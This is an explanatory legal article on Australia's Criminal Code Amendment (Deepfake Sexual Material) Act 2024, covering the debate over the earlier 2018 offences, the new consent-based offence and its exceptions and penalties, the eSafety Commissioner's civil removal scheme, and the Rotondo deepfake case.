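# Australia's Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024

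## Did Australian law already cover sexual deepfakes before the Act?

The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 is an Australian federal law that makes it a crime to send or publish sexual material of an adult online without that person's consent. It applies to genuine material and to deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, videos or recordings of a real person made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) or other software. The Act amends the Criminal Code, the schedule to the Criminal Code Act 1995 that contains most federal offences, and took effect on 3 September 2024. It replaced offences that Parliament had created six years earlier. In 2024, politicians and lawyers disagreed about whether those offences already covered deepfakes.

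The term "deepfake" combines "deep learning", a branch of AI, with "fake". Many sexual deepfakes put one person's face on another person's body, which people could do with photo-editing software long before AI. AI reduced the expertise, cost and time required, as the federal Attorney-General's Department told a Senate inquiry into the bill. *Key Issues* (2024), by the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee, cites an estimate by Sensity AI that 90 to 95 per cent of deepfakes are non-consensual pornography, and another study's finding that 99 per cent of the victims of deepfake pornography are women.

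Federal offences in this field require the use of a "carriage service" because of limits in the Constitution. The federal government, known as the Commonwealth, can legislate only on subjects the Constitution gives it, which include telecommunications but not crime in general. Hansard (2024), the official record of debates, reports that Julian Hill, a government MP, told the House of Representatives on 2 July 2024 that the Commonwealth could punish the sharing of sexual deepfakes over telecommunications networks, but arguably not the mere making of them. The Telecommunications Act 1997 defines a carriage service as one that carries communications by guided or unguided electromagnetic energy, which in practice means signals along a cable or through the air. This covers phone calls, text messages, emails and social media posts, but not a printed photograph that one person hands to another.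 Once prosecutors prove the conduct itself, section 475.1B of the Code creates a presumption that the accused used a carriage service, as the Senate committee's *Introduction* (2024) explains.

The bill grew out of a May 2024 meeting on gender-based violence of National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets state and territory leaders. Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General in Anthony Albanese's Labor government, introduced it on 5 June. Dreyfus (2024), in *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024*, told the House that the government would repeal the existing offences and replace them with new ones based on a "consent" model, to better cover both artificial and real material. In that speech, he did not explain where the existing offences fell short.

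### The offences of 2018

For about twenty years, section 474.17 of the Criminal Code has made it an offence to use a carriage service to menace, harass or cause offence. The section is not specific to images. A threatening phone call or an abusive post can breach it if reasonable people would regard the conduct as menacing, harassing or offensive in all the circumstances.

In 2018 Parliament added a heavier offence on top of this one through the Enhancing Online Safety (Non-consensual Sharing of Intimate Images) Act, introduced by the Coalition government of the Liberal and National parties. The Act was first meant to set up a civil scheme for getting intimate images taken down, but after negotiation with Labor and the crossbench (members outside the two main blocs) it also created new criminal offences. Speaking for the Coalition on the deepfake bill, Paul Fletcher (2024) reminded the House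 in *Second Reading Speech* that a Labor member had once described the 2018 laws as Labor's "clear and longstanding position".

To prove the more serious offence, in the old section 474.17A, a prosecutor first had to prove the ordinary offence of using a carriage service in a menacing, harassing or offensive way. The prosecutor then had to prove that the accused had done so by transmitting "private sexual material". The maximum penalty was six years' imprisonment, or seven if courts had already made certain civil penalty orders (orders to pay money for breaking a regulatory law) against the same person.

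A deepfake counted as "private sexual material" only if it met both parts of the definition. First, it had to be a sexual depiction of an adult, which included a person who only "appears to be" engaged in a sexual pose or activity. Second, the circumstances had to be ones that reasonable people would regard as creating an expectation of privacy. A convincing fake plainly met the first part, and the argument in 2024 was about whether it met the second.

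### The prosecutors' doubt

The Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions (CDPP), who prosecutes federal offences, told the Senate inquiry that the definition of private sexual material covered some deepfakes but not others. If an offender put a victim's face onto a publicly available pornographic video, the CDPP argued, the result would generally not be private sexual material, because her face would be the only part of her in it, and nobody has an expectation of privacy in a depiction of their face. If the offender instead edited other sexual activity into a sexual image that the victim had shared in private, or that someone had taken without her knowledge, the result would be private sexual material even though that activity never happened, because the original image was private.

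On this reasoning, an expectation of privacy must exist in the picture the offender started with, and editing can neither create nor remove it. Two women could therefore suffer the same humiliation from equally convincing fakes, but the heavier offence could apply only to the fake made from a private picture. The "nudifying" apps that the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, described to the Senate committee need only an ordinary photograph of a clothed person, so on the CDPP's logic their output would often have fallen outside the heavier offence too.

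The government adopted the CDPP's conclusion but gave a different reason. In the bill's explanatory memorandum, which sets out what the clauses mean, the government argued that an expectation of privacy "may not attach" to a deepfake because the victim takes no part in creating the false version of herself. This reason is weaker than the CDPP's, because a woman secretly filmed in her bedroom takes no part in creating the recording either, yet she clearly has an expectation of privacy. The CDPP's second example also includes a picture taken without the victim's knowledge.

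### The case that no gap existed

Fletcher put four objections to the House on 25 June 2024. His main one relied on the 2018 supplementary explanatory memorandum, which said the phrase "appears to depict" was there to capture altered or doctored material. The memorandum's example, a face from an innocuous image transposed onto another person's body in a sexual pose, was nearly the same as the CDPP's example of what the law did not cover. He also argued that the Privacy Act already attaches obligations to facial images that identify a person, so it was odd to deny that a face could carry an expectation of privacy under the Criminal Code. He complained that the government had produced no body of evidence that the existing offences were failing. Finally, he suggested that if the definition really was in doubt, the government could add a short provision declaring that people can generally expect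 privacy in any sexual material that includes their likeness.

In August, Senator Paul Scarr (2024), the Coalition's deputy chair of the Senate committee, observed in *Additional Comments by Senator Paul Scarr* that the CDPP had cited no case authority, and he presumed that no court had tested the question. In response to the privacy point, he suggested that a person's expectation of privacy is surely highest when someone wants to attach her face to pornography. He also could not see what purpose the words "appears to be engaged in" had ever served if the definition did not extend to fakes of this kind.

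The CDPP applied the privacy test to the material used to make a deepfake, while Scarr applied it to the finished image, asking whether a reasonable person would think such a picture of someone ought to stay private. The definition did not settle which approach was right.

Some of the opposition's points are weaker than they look. The words "appears to be" still had an effect on the CDPP's reading, because they covered the doctored private image in the second example. The Privacy Act is also a loose analogy, because it governs how agencies and organisations handle personal information, not whether the circumstances of a sexual depiction are private. The absence of case law left both readings open, so it favoured neither Scarr nor the CDPP.

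The 2018 memorandum is stronger evidence that the law already covered sexual deepfakes, because its drafters used a face transposed onto another body as an example of private sexual material. An Australian court may consult the memorandum where a provision is ambiguous, but the words of the statute prevail. A defence lawyer could have replied that the passage explains only the "appears to" half of the definition, and the drafters did not specify that the other body came from public pornography. Still, it would be strange for them to choose an example that usually failed the other half.

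Civil law gives the opposition some further support. The Online Safety Act 2021, under which the eSafety Commissioner acts against people who post intimate images, has a privacy test similar to the one in the old Code. Yet the Commissioner told the Senate committee that the scheme applied to synthetic material, including deepfakes. Her interpretation could not bind a criminal court, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that no one can expect privacy in a fake.

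The Law Council of Australia, the national body of the legal profession, took a position between these two views. In *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024* (2024), it called for clear and certain federal offences against this form of abuse and supported passing the bill with changes to the drafting. In its submission to the inquiry, which Scarr quoted, it agreed that the existing aggravated offences "may not apply to deepfake material". But it thought deepfakes were likely to fall under the ordinary offence in section 474.17, which did not depend on the privacy definition. If that is right, sharing a sexual deepfake was already a federal crime whenever a court would find it menacing, harassing or offensive, and the doubt concerned only the aggravated offences.

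### The government's reply

Scarr had recommended that the Senate consider keeping features of the old framework and amending it to meet the CDPP's concern. The Attorney-General's Department, in *Government Response to Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs inquiry*, "noted" this recommendation, although it accepted all four of the committee's own. It explained that the new offences are technology neutral, meaning they apply whether material is unaltered or has been created or changed with software. That is true, but it does not answer Scarr's point, because by the department's own account the Law Council had praised section 474.17 for the same quality. The Senate's Scrutiny of Bills Committee, which checks bills for their effect on individual rights, had raised a similar point in June, asking whether the government had considered keeping the existing offence and adding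 a new one for deepfakes alone.

The opposition had the stronger argument about what the 2018 law meant, because the law's drafters wrote that they intended it to cover transposed faces, and a court could have given effect to that intention without straining the text. Even so, the government was more persuasive on whether Parliament should act. The CDPP decides which federal charges go to court, so an offence that the chief prosecutor believes will fail in court is of little use to a victim, however a judge might eventually have ruled. According to Hansard, Hill defended the bill by speaking of a "legal grey zone", which is a fairer description of the earlier law than a gap.

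The grey zone was a reason to clarify the definition, but it does not by itself explain why the government repealed the whole offence, and nobody directly answered Fletcher's question about a short amendment. The policy justification is stronger. The old offence required a prosecutor to show that the conduct was menacing, harassing or offensive and that the material was private, whereas the new one depends on whether the person depicted consented to the sharing and on what the accused knew or disregarded about that consent. Someone could reasonably prefer the new approach for genuine images as much as for fake ones, and the Senate committee endorsed it on roughly those terms. But it changed how the law defined the wrong, which went well beyond fixing the law for deepfakes.

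### State and territory offences

States and territories had their own offences alongside the federal ones. The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties and Scarlet Alliance, an organisation that represents sex workers, argued in a joint submission that state and territory laws already dealt with the non-consensual distribution of intimate images and that the bill would overlap with them. The Queensland Police Service told the Senate committee that, in Queensland, a person commits an offence by sharing an intimate image without consent in a way that would cause the other person distress, and faces up to three years' imprisonment. The Northern Territory has offences for capturing such material without consent and for showing or supplying it. According to the Law Council, maximum penalties across the states and territories were around three years, half of what the bill proposed.

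The Attorney-General's Department responded to the overlap by saying that the federal offences would complement the state and territory offences, and that state and territory police could investigate and charge under either. It said this would matter most in domestic violence cases, because local police usually respond first. Another reason for a federal offence is that its elements are the same across the country, whereas the Australian Human Rights Commission called the existing state and territory provisions inconsistent and "a patchwork of protections".

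Both replies are sound defences of having a federal offence, but they support this bill less strongly, because such an offence had existed since 2018 and state police were already dealing with that overlap.

### Passage through Parliament

Even so, Fletcher told the House that the Coalition supported the bill's intention and would not oppose it there, though he wanted close scrutiny. His colleague Nola Marino took the same line on 2 July but questioned the removal of the statutory definition of consent, one of several complaints about the drafting made in both chambers. Marino, who had given hundreds of online safety talks in schools, told the House about pupils whose faces other people had put on sexualised bodies without using AI. Independent MP Kate Chaney (2024), in *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024*, called the bill important and said it met a need to strengthen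 the existing offences.

Hansard shows that the House was still debating the bill when other business interrupted Marino's speech. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the House's vote to the next day, 3 July. The Senate had already sent the bill's provisions to its committee on 27 June, with a deadline of 8 August. The committee published 35 submissions and held one public hearing, on 23 July. The Law Council's submission arrived a week after the hearing, so senators never got to question its witnesses about section 474.17. Scarr blamed the government's timetable, but stressed that there was "no policy difference" between the parties. He asked for an independent review of the law after two years. The government agreed only to review one of the conditions for the heavier penalty.

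The committee's majority urged the Senate to pass the bill quickly, and the Senate debated it on 19 August. David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory, told Riotact (2024), a Canberra news site, that the bill was stuck in a "legislative logjam" and might pass under a guillotine, a procedure that lets a majority of senators cut off debate and force a vote. The bill passed on 21 August, and Dreyfus (2024) announced its passage the same day in *New criminal laws to combat sexually explicit deepfakes*. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* (2024) gives the date of assent as 2 September, and the new offences applied from the following day.

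## What does the Act make a crime, and is it drafted too broadly?

Section 474.17A, the core of the 2024 Act, makes it an offence to use a phone or internet service to send sexual material depicting an adult, knowing that the adult does not consent or being reckless about whether they do. The maximum penalty is six years' imprisonment. The offence covers some conduct that few people would want to punish, such as posting a holiday photograph with a topless sunbather in the background. Parliament added an exception for such conduct instead of narrowing the offence, and much of the criticism of the drafting concerns that choice.

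### The elements of the offence

The wording published by the Federal Register of Legislation requires the accused to have used a carriage service to transmit material of another person. "Transmit" includes making material available, publishing, distributing, advertising and promoting it, so emailing a video to one friend or advertising it online counts as transmitting it.

The section applies only if the person depicted is, or appears to be, 18 or older. Material showing someone younger comes under the Code's offences for child abuse material, which also cover images generated by AI. Because appearance is enough, the section can apply even if a person who looks like an adult turns out to be 17.

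The material must depict, or appear to depict, the person in a sexual pose or sexual activity, or the person's sexual organs, anal region or, if the person is female, breasts. A picture of genitals or a woman's breasts qualifies even if nothing else about it is sexual.

Finally, the sender must know that the person depicted does not consent to the transmission, or be reckless about whether they do. A woman who lets her boyfriend film her does not thereby consent to his posting the film.

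Subsection (2) applies equally to real and altered material, and a note gives deepfakes as an example. Prosecutors therefore do not need to prove whether a video is genuine. That could be hard to prove, because the Australian Federal Police told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee that people increasingly cannot detect deepfakes by looking at them.

The offence has four exceptions. They cover transmission that:

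- is necessary for, or helps with, enforcing a law, monitoring compliance or investigating a breach
- is for court or tribunal proceedings
- has a genuine medical or scientific purpose
- a reasonable person would consider acceptable.

A court decides what a reasonable person would accept by looking at the content of the material, the circumstances of the transmission, the age, intellectual capacity and vulnerability of the person depicted, the effect on that person's privacy, their relationship with the sender and anything else relevant. The Act has no specific exception for news reporting, art or satire, so a journalist or cartoonist would usually have to rely on this general reasonable-person exception.

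### Senders who also made the material

Section 474.17AA(5) raises the maximum sentence to seven years if the sender "was responsible for the creation or alteration of the material". The Attorney-General's Department argued to the Senate inquiry that making a sexual deepfake and sending it is worse than passing on someone else's, particularly because offenders use such material for exploitation, extortion and harassment.

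The wording also covers genuine films, however. A man who films his partner with her agreement and later posts the film has both created and shared the material, so he appears to face seven years. If she had filmed herself and sent him the film, he would face six for posting it. The department's argument about deepfakes does not justify making the penalty for sharing a genuine film depend on who filmed it.

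Sections 474.17AB and 474.17B deal with overlapping charges. A court cannot convict someone of both the basic and the aggravated offence for the same conduct. If a jury is not satisfied that the accused made the deepfake but is sure that he sent it unlawfully, the jury can convict him of the basic offence instead, provided he has had a fair chance to answer that charge.

The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills objected to part of section 474.17AB, which deals with the other seven-year offence, for people who already have at least three civil penalty orders against them. If an appeal court later overturns those orders and the conviction depended on them, the trial court must set the conviction aside when the person applies. Prosecutors can then prosecute the person for the basic offence. The committee pointed out that the person could stand trial twice on the same facts, although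 the first court had already found the basic offence proved. Dreyfus replied that offenders should remain accountable for their conduct. That is a reason to preserve a conviction for the basic offence, but Parliament could have let the court substitute that conviction without a second trial.

The offences apply to material transmitted after the Act commenced, even if it was made earlier. A person who made a deepfake in 2023 and posted it in October 2024 could therefore face the seven-year maximum. The department said this was not retrospective, because the crime is complete only when the person sends the material, and the CDPP said the federal child sex offences take a similar approach. The argument is sound for anyone who posted the material after commencement, since they could have avoided liability by not posting it. The law is less clear for a person who posted an image before September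 2024 and left it online. "Transmit" includes "make available", so a prosecutor might argue that the transmission continued after the Act commenced.

### Three cases

Suppose a man, without asking his colleague, puts her face on a pornographic performer's body and posts the video on a forum. He has used the internet to publish material that appears to depict an adult in sexual activity, and he could hardly claim he believed she had consented. Because he made the video, the maximum sentence is seven years in prison. It no longer matters that he used only his colleague's face, in which the CDPP thought she could have no expectation of privacy. The performer may also be a victim, because the video shows her body and she may not have consented to the altered version being circulated.

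If a man sees a sexual deepfake of a woman on a forum and forwards it to a group chat, he faces a maximum of six years in prison, because he did not make the video. The prosecutor does not have to prove that he meant to humiliate the woman or knew that the video was fake. If he never thought about whether she agreed to it being shared, the Act treats him as reckless.

The third case is a tourist who posts a photograph online of his friends at the beach, with a topless stranger recognisable behind them. On the words of the section, he has committed an offence that carries up to six years in prison, because the photograph shows her breasts and he gave no thought to her consent. The old privacy test would probably have protected him, because she was sunbathing in public. The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills was concerned about this kind of situation. It asked whether the offence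 would cover non-sexual nudity where nobody expects privacy and the sender cannot realistically ask for consent.

The tourist would have to rely on the exception for acceptable conduct. A wide shot in a holiday album would very likely qualify, but a close-up of the stranger on a voyeurism site would not. If the topless stranger were a man, the offence would not cover the photograph.

### Consent and recklessness

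The Act does not define consent. The Attorney-General's Department told the Senate inquiry that the word has its ordinary meaning of free and voluntary agreement, which excludes agreement obtained through fear, force or deception. It said the bill did not spell this out because the reform was narrow, the Law Reform Commission was already examining consent, and the Code should use the word consistently.

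Several witnesses wanted the law to define consent. Nicole Lambert, of the National Association of Services Against Sexual Violence, warned that defence lawyers could exploit uncertainty about its meaning. Angela Lynch, of the Queensland Sexual Assault Network, wanted the law to require affirmative consent so that it would properly address coercive control. Jonathan Clough, a law professor, preferred the Victorian approach, under which a person must positively communicate consent and others cannot assume it.

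Defining consent would make little difference in most deepfake cases, because nobody asked the victim. It matters more for genuine images within relationships. The ordinary meaning of consent deals with a partner who agreed under threat, but it gives less guidance when a partner stayed silent, or agreed to share a picture with one person and later found that others had it.

Clough also saw an oddity in the offence. He tentatively read it as not requiring the prosecution to prove that the person depicted did not consent. The prosecution has to prove only what the accused knew or disregarded about consent. This makes no difference if the accused knew there was no consent, because a person can only know something that is true. But it could affect a reckless accused, such as a man who posts a picture of his girlfriend without wondering whether she minds. If she merely would have agreed beforehand,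 he has not transmitted it with her consent. If she had already told a mutual friend to get him to post it, and he never heard, he could satisfy the words of the section even though she did consent.

A court might well avoid that result. The section's heading refers to transmitting material "without consent", and the explanatory memorandum described the offences as depending on whether the person depicted consents. The exception for acceptable conduct would probably protect the boyfriend too. But Clough's reading follows the text more closely, and Parliament could have removed the doubt by listing the absence of consent as a separate element.

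The Act also extends the meaning of recklessness. Under section 5.4 of the Criminal Code, a person is normally reckless about a circumstance if they are aware of a substantial risk that it exists and unjustifiably take that risk. Under section 474.17A, a person is also reckless if they give no thought to whether the other person is consenting. The forwarder in the group chat might not be reckless under the usual test, because someone who never thought about consent was not aware of any risk.

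The Law Council told the Senate inquiry that recklessness was an insufficient mental element for offences with maximum sentences of six and seven years. Asher Flynn, a professor who also gave evidence, thought the extended rule was useful because it prompts people to consider consent before they share. Her argument is persuasive for deepfakes and leaked intimate images, since the usual test would favour people who forward them without thinking about consent. It is less persuasive for nudity in general, because a person can post a beach photograph, or a link to commercial pornography, without considering consent at all.

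### Which material counts

The Act also leaves "sexual pose" undefined. The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills objected that people should be able to tell from an offence what they may and may not do. The committee's *Scrutiny Digest 9 of 2024* (2024) summarises Dreyfus's reply of 12 July 2024. He pointed out that the Code already used the term in its definitions of child abuse material and private sexual material. He preferred to let courts interpret it in line with social norms, because a fixed definition might go on criminalising conduct that people had come to accept.

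The committee accepted that "sexual pose" would be difficult to define, though it observed that such a pose may be easier to identify in a child than in an adult. Pictures of genitals or of a woman's breasts qualify whatever the pose, so the uncertainty will matter mainly for pictures of people who are at least partly covered, such as a woman falsely shown in lingerie.

Clough raised a different problem, that the offence does not require a fake to be realistic. The note to subsection (2) refers to "a realistic but false depiction", but the operative words are only "depicts, or appears to depict". An obvious cartoon of a naked politician arguably depicts the politician, so the cartoonist would again need the exception for acceptable conduct. The federal police supported the drafting because it was technology neutral, and the department said the wording removed any doubt that realistic fakes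 were covered. Neither reply answers Clough's concern about unrealistic fakes.

The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties and Scarlet Alliance complained that the offence was too narrow in one respect, because it does not cover material that only alludes to a person's involvement in sexual activity. A fake advertisement for a woman's sexual services could be very damaging even if it showed her fully clothed and depicted nothing on the list.

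It is also unclear whether the offence covers sound recordings. The note to subsection (2) mentions audio, and AI can imitate voices convincingly. But a recording cannot show a body part, so a fake one could come within the offence only if it "depicts" the person engaging in sexual activity. Section 473.1 of the Code suggests that it does not. The section defines "depict" to include containing data from which someone can obtain a visual image, and uses "describe" for data that produces text or sounds. Section 474.17A uses only "depict". A defendant could therefore make a respectable argument that the offence excludes audio, but the definition is not exhaustive and the note shows that the drafters wanted to cover audio, so a court could still decide that it counts.

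### The exception for acceptable conduct

The Law Council and Clough thought acceptability should be an element of the offence, as it is in Victoria. The prosecution would then have to prove in every case that the transmission was contrary to community standards. Under the Act, the defendant must raise the matter first.

The Act imposes only an evidential burden on the defendant, which the Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills explains as pointing to evidence that suggests a reasonable possibility that the exception applies. For the tourist at the beach, the photograph itself might be enough. The prosecution must then disprove the exception beyond reasonable doubt. Fletcher therefore overstated the burden when he told the House that a defendant would have to prove acceptability on the balance of probabilities. The government's explanatory memorandum was also unclear, because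 it described the "burden of proof" as falling on the defendant.

Even an evidential burden needs a justification. Under the Attorney-General's Department's guide to drafting offences, a matter belongs in a defence only if it meets two conditions. It must be peculiarly within the defendant's knowledge, and disproving it must cost the prosecution much more trouble and money than proving it would cost the defendant. The explanatory memorandum argued that it would be easy and more cost effective for people to describe why they thought a transmission was legitimate. The committee replied that cost effectiveness was not the test.

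Dreyfus maintained in his letter that all the exceptions met both conditions. This is hard to accept for the law enforcement and court proceedings exceptions, because police and courts have their own records of why someone sent the material. The committee found his explanation insufficient. It was equally unconvinced about the acceptability exception, because a defendant has no special knowledge of what a reasonable person would think, and a jury can often judge a person's age or vulnerability from the material. It also pointed out that the Code already required prosecutors to prove what reasonable people would regard as menacing, harassing or offensive.

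Dreyfus answered that the circumstances of a transmission would be uniquely within the defendant's knowledge. Some circumstances will be, such as a private conversation in which a couple discussed sharing a picture. But he did not directly explain why acceptability could not be an element of the offence. He also said that the exception would prevent overly broad criminalisation, which the committee took as a sign that the offence was too broad without it.

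The committee discussed Dreyfus's example of a person who downloads commercial material online and expects that the people in it have consented. It thought this person could be prosecuted and would have to raise the exception at trial. But someone who considered the question and honestly expected consent may not have been reckless, in which case they would not need the exception. The exception matters more for someone who shares the same material without thinking about consent.

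The civil liberties council and Scarlet Alliance were concerned that the prosecution no longer had to prove an expectation of privacy, and that under the exception defendants could now argue that a reasonable person would accept the transmission.

The committee had the stronger argument. If community standards distinguish criminal conduct from sharing a holiday photograph, they belong in the definition of the offence. Leaving them in an exception may matter little at trial, because the defendant's burden is light and the prosecution must still disprove the exception. It matters more before trial because, as the Law Council warned, the breadth of the offence leaves police and prosecutors to decide which technical breaches deserve a charge.

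Senators could read the committee's view of the Attorney-General's reply before voting, as Scarr had asked. The committee published its view on 14 August, a week before the bill passed. The Act kept acceptability as an exception.

### Penalties

The six-year maximum is about twice the usual state maximum, and the Law Council warned that people facing federal charges could be treated more harshly than those facing state charges for the same conduct. Since state police can use either set of offences, the maximum may depend on which they choose. The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties and Scarlet Alliance called the penalties excessive and said a seven-year maximum could make offenders eligible for supervision or detention after their sentences end.

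The Australian Human Rights Commission defended the penalties as reflecting the severe harm to victims and the need for deterrence, and the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee agreed that they were proportionate. The offence that the Act replaced carried the same six-year maximum when Parliament repealed it, but it applied only to private material and to conduct that was menacing, harassing or offensive. The new offence also covers less serious conduct.

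The six-year maximum is for the worst cases, and a court can sentence someone who carelessly forwards material far more lightly than someone who runs a campaign of abuse. The maximum is easier to defend as a limit for such campaigns than as a measure of how serious all the conduct covered by the section is.

### Offenders under 18

The age requirement in section 474.17A applies to the person depicted, not the sender. Criminal responsibility for federal offences begins at ten, so a 15-year-old who makes and shares a sexual deepfake of a teacher can commit the seven-year offence. Independent Schools Australia told the Senate inquiry of several recent incidents in which students had made or shared sexual deepfakes of other students and of staff.

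The law presumes that children between 10 and 14 are incapable of crime unless the prosecution proves that they knew their conduct was seriously wrong. Older teenagers do not have that protection. The Law Council wanted prosecutions of anyone under 16 to require the CDPP's consent, and police to be able to issue cautions instead of laying charges. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, suggested adding the offender's age to the matters courts consider under the exception for acceptable conduct. That list includes the age of the person depicted but not the offender's, although a court could perhaps consider the offender's age as another relevant matter.

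The authorities replied that they already exercise discretion. Ian McCartney, a deputy commissioner of the federal police, said his force had never used the old legislation to charge anyone under 18. The CDPP said an Assistant Director or someone more senior must decide whether to prosecute a juvenile. This restraint is reassuring, but it depends on policy, and the Act contains none of the safeguards the Law Council proposed.

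As a result, the CDPP would need the Attorney-General's consent to prosecute the 15-year-old for making a deepfake of a classmate, because the charge would be a child abuse material offence, but it could prosecute him without consent for making one of his teacher. This is an odd difference between two similar cases.

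## What does the eSafety Commissioner do that a criminal court does not?

The eSafety Commissioner can get a sexual deepfake taken off the internet, usually without going to court, whereas a criminal court deals mainly with the person who shared it. In eSafety's *Senate Standing Committee Opening Statement* to the 2024 Senate inquiry, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said that many people who complain to her office "just want the imagery taken down" and do not want to pursue a criminal case.

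The Online Safety Act 2021 prohibits a person from posting, or threatening to post, an intimate image of someone else without consent if either of them ordinarily lives in Australia.

### From complaint to penalty

The person depicted, or someone she has authorised, first complains to the Commissioner's office, known as eSafety. She does not need to know who posted the image. eSafety then usually asks the website or platform informally to remove it.

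In its submission to the inquiry, eSafety (2024) reported receiving 7,267 complaints about intimate images in the 2023–24 financial year. Its informal action succeeded in over 80 per cent of instances, so it issued few formal removal notices. More than half of the complaints concerned threats to share an image, where there is often nothing to remove. In those cases eSafety typically alerts the platform to the account behind the threat.

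The 80 per cent figure is the success rate of eSafety's informal actions, not the share of the 7,267 complainants who had an image taken down. The failures mostly involved pornography sites, particularly those that publish hacked or leaked pictures. Many of these sites have no contact point, hide which company hosts them or operate from overseas. When eSafety cannot get an image removed, it asks search engines to stop listing it.

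If an informal request fails, the Commissioner can issue a removal notice to the person who posted the image, the platform or the company that hosts it. She must first be satisfied that the person depicted did not consent (*eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)*, Federal Court of Australia, 2025). Someone who receives a notice for posting an image normally has 24 hours to take all reasonable steps to remove it. The Commissioner can also give that person a remedial direction, which might require them to delete their copies and not post any more.

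The Commissioner can give a formal warning, which carries no fine, or an infringement notice, which works like an on-the-spot fine. As a last resort, she can ask the Federal Court for a civil penalty of up to 500 penalty units for each breach. Each day that a person ignores a removal notice counts as a separate breach. Federal law sets fines in penalty units, and the value of a unit rises over time. The maximum penalty was $111,000 in late 2022 and $156,500 a year later. By late 2025 it was $165,000, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Bill to allow victims of AI deepfakes to sue for emotional damages*.

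A civil case is easier to prove than a prosecution under the 2024 Act. The Commissioner only has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities, and she does not have to show what the person who posted the image knew about consent. Anyone who claims to have had consent must point to some evidence of it. The civil scheme also covers a nude photograph of a stranger labelled with the victim's name. eSafety was concerned that the criminal offence might not cover such an image, because the government's explanatory memorandum said an image had to closely or reasonably resemble the victim.

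The civil scheme is narrower in other respects, since it still has a privacy test. It also cannot lead to imprisonment. Inman Grant told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee that the scheme was a way of remedying harm and that the criminal law was for the more egregious cases. The Australian Federal Police Association was less confident in civil action, telling the committee that proceedings are expensive and that an offender with a low income and few assets is effectively immune to them.

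### The case against Antonio Rotondo

According to the Commissioner, Antonio Rotondo, an Australian man living in the Philippines, was the first person to face a civil penalty under the Online Safety Act. Between November 2022 and May 2023 he posted 12 sexual deepfakes of six Australian public figures on a website devoted to deepfakes. He made them by finding pictures of the women online and uploading them to a webpage that generated naked or partly naked versions.

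On 5 May 2023 eSafety emailed him a removal notice and a remedial direction covering two of the women. He replied that evening that he did not live in Australia and that the notice meant nothing to him. "Get an arrest warrant if you think you are right," he wrote. Over the next three weeks he posted six more deepfakes, some in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. eSafety sent him two infringement notices for $3,300 each, which he did not pay.

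Rotondo flew to Australia for a holiday in October 2023, and the Australian Federal Police told the Commissioner that he had arrived. She began proceedings on 19 October. The next day a judge ordered him to take the images down, post no others and keep the court documents confidential.

The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)* (2023) records that Rotondo instead left the images online and emailed the documents, including the confidential list of the women's names, to eSafety and 49 other addresses, some of which appeared to belong to media outlets. He also attached deepfakes of other people. Queensland police arrested him the next day on separate state charges. In December the Federal Court fined him $25,000 for contempt.

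About a week after his arrest, Rotondo gave eSafety his login details and its investigators removed the images. Two of them had been online for almost a year. Justice Longbottom, who decided the penalty, accepted that the images would probably never have come down without his cooperation. The removal notice had achieved nothing in the six months before his arrest. Such notices are weak against someone who lives abroad, posts on an uncooperative website and does not care about Australian law.

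In September 2025 the judge ordered him to pay $343,500, plus the Commissioner's costs. The sum consisted of:

- $93,500 for the six posts before the removal notice
- $210,000 for the six posts after it, at $35,000 each
- $40,000 for ignoring the removal notice and the remedial direction.

The Commissioner had asked for a penalty of between $400,000 and $450,000. The theoretical maximum was about $54 million, nearly all of it for the 175 days Rotondo had disobeyed the notice and the direction. He told the court he had no money but produced no evidence of his finances. The judge accepted that he was not well-resourced, so the police association's objection may well apply to him.

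eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* called the result a strong message to anyone who carries out this kind of abuse. The penalty is payable to the Commonwealth, however, and the women receive none of it. One of them had written in her complaint that she felt "violated, vulnerable and completely without agency", even though the video was clearly fake.

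The judgment is also relevant to the earlier argument about whether anyone can expect privacy in a deepfake. Rotondo made his deepfakes from pictures he had found online, but Justice Longbottom was still satisfied that they met the privacy test in the Online Safety Act. This gives the opposition's reading of the old law some support, but not much, because Rotondo had admitted liability and nobody argued the point.

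### Which law put Rotondo in jail?

Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) reports that a Queensland judge sentenced Rotondo to two years in prison around the start of September 2026. He had pleaded not guilty, but a jury convicted him of 11 counts of stalking, five of distributing intimate images and one of distributing child exploitation material. His victims in that case included students at a Brisbane private school and participants in Brisbane Fashion Week. He had emailed images of current and former students to the school's administration. Rotondo had already served the two years while awaiting trial and remained in custody on other charges.

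The 2024 Act played no part in this. The Federal Court's 2025 judgment records that the police charges were under Queensland's own Criminal Code, and Rotondo committed the offences before his arrest in October 2023, nearly a year before the Act commenced.

His conviction supports the civil liberties groups' argument that state law could already deal with sexual deepfakes. However, it does not show that state law was adequate everywhere, because the case was extreme and prosecutors could also rely on stalking and on images of children.

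### The offence that depends on three civil penalties

Section 474.17AA(1) of the Criminal Code links the civil and criminal systems. The offence carries up to seven years in prison and applies only to people who already have at least three civil penalty orders against them for breaches of the Online Safety Act.

Sexual Assault Services Victoria and the Australian Human Rights Commission told the Senate inquiry that one civil order should be enough for the heavier penalty to apply. Sexual Assault Services Victoria thought many offenders would have produced a lot of material before anyone investigated them for a civil breach. The Human Rights Commission objected that people would have to suffer several breaches before the heavier penalty became available. Noelle Martin, a campaigner who has been a victim of sexual deepfakes, pointed out that the heavier penalty depends on the eSafety Commissioner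 seeking civil penalties, which the Commissioner had seldom done. The Queensland Police Service said police might not know about civil orders because they do not appear on an interstate criminal history check.

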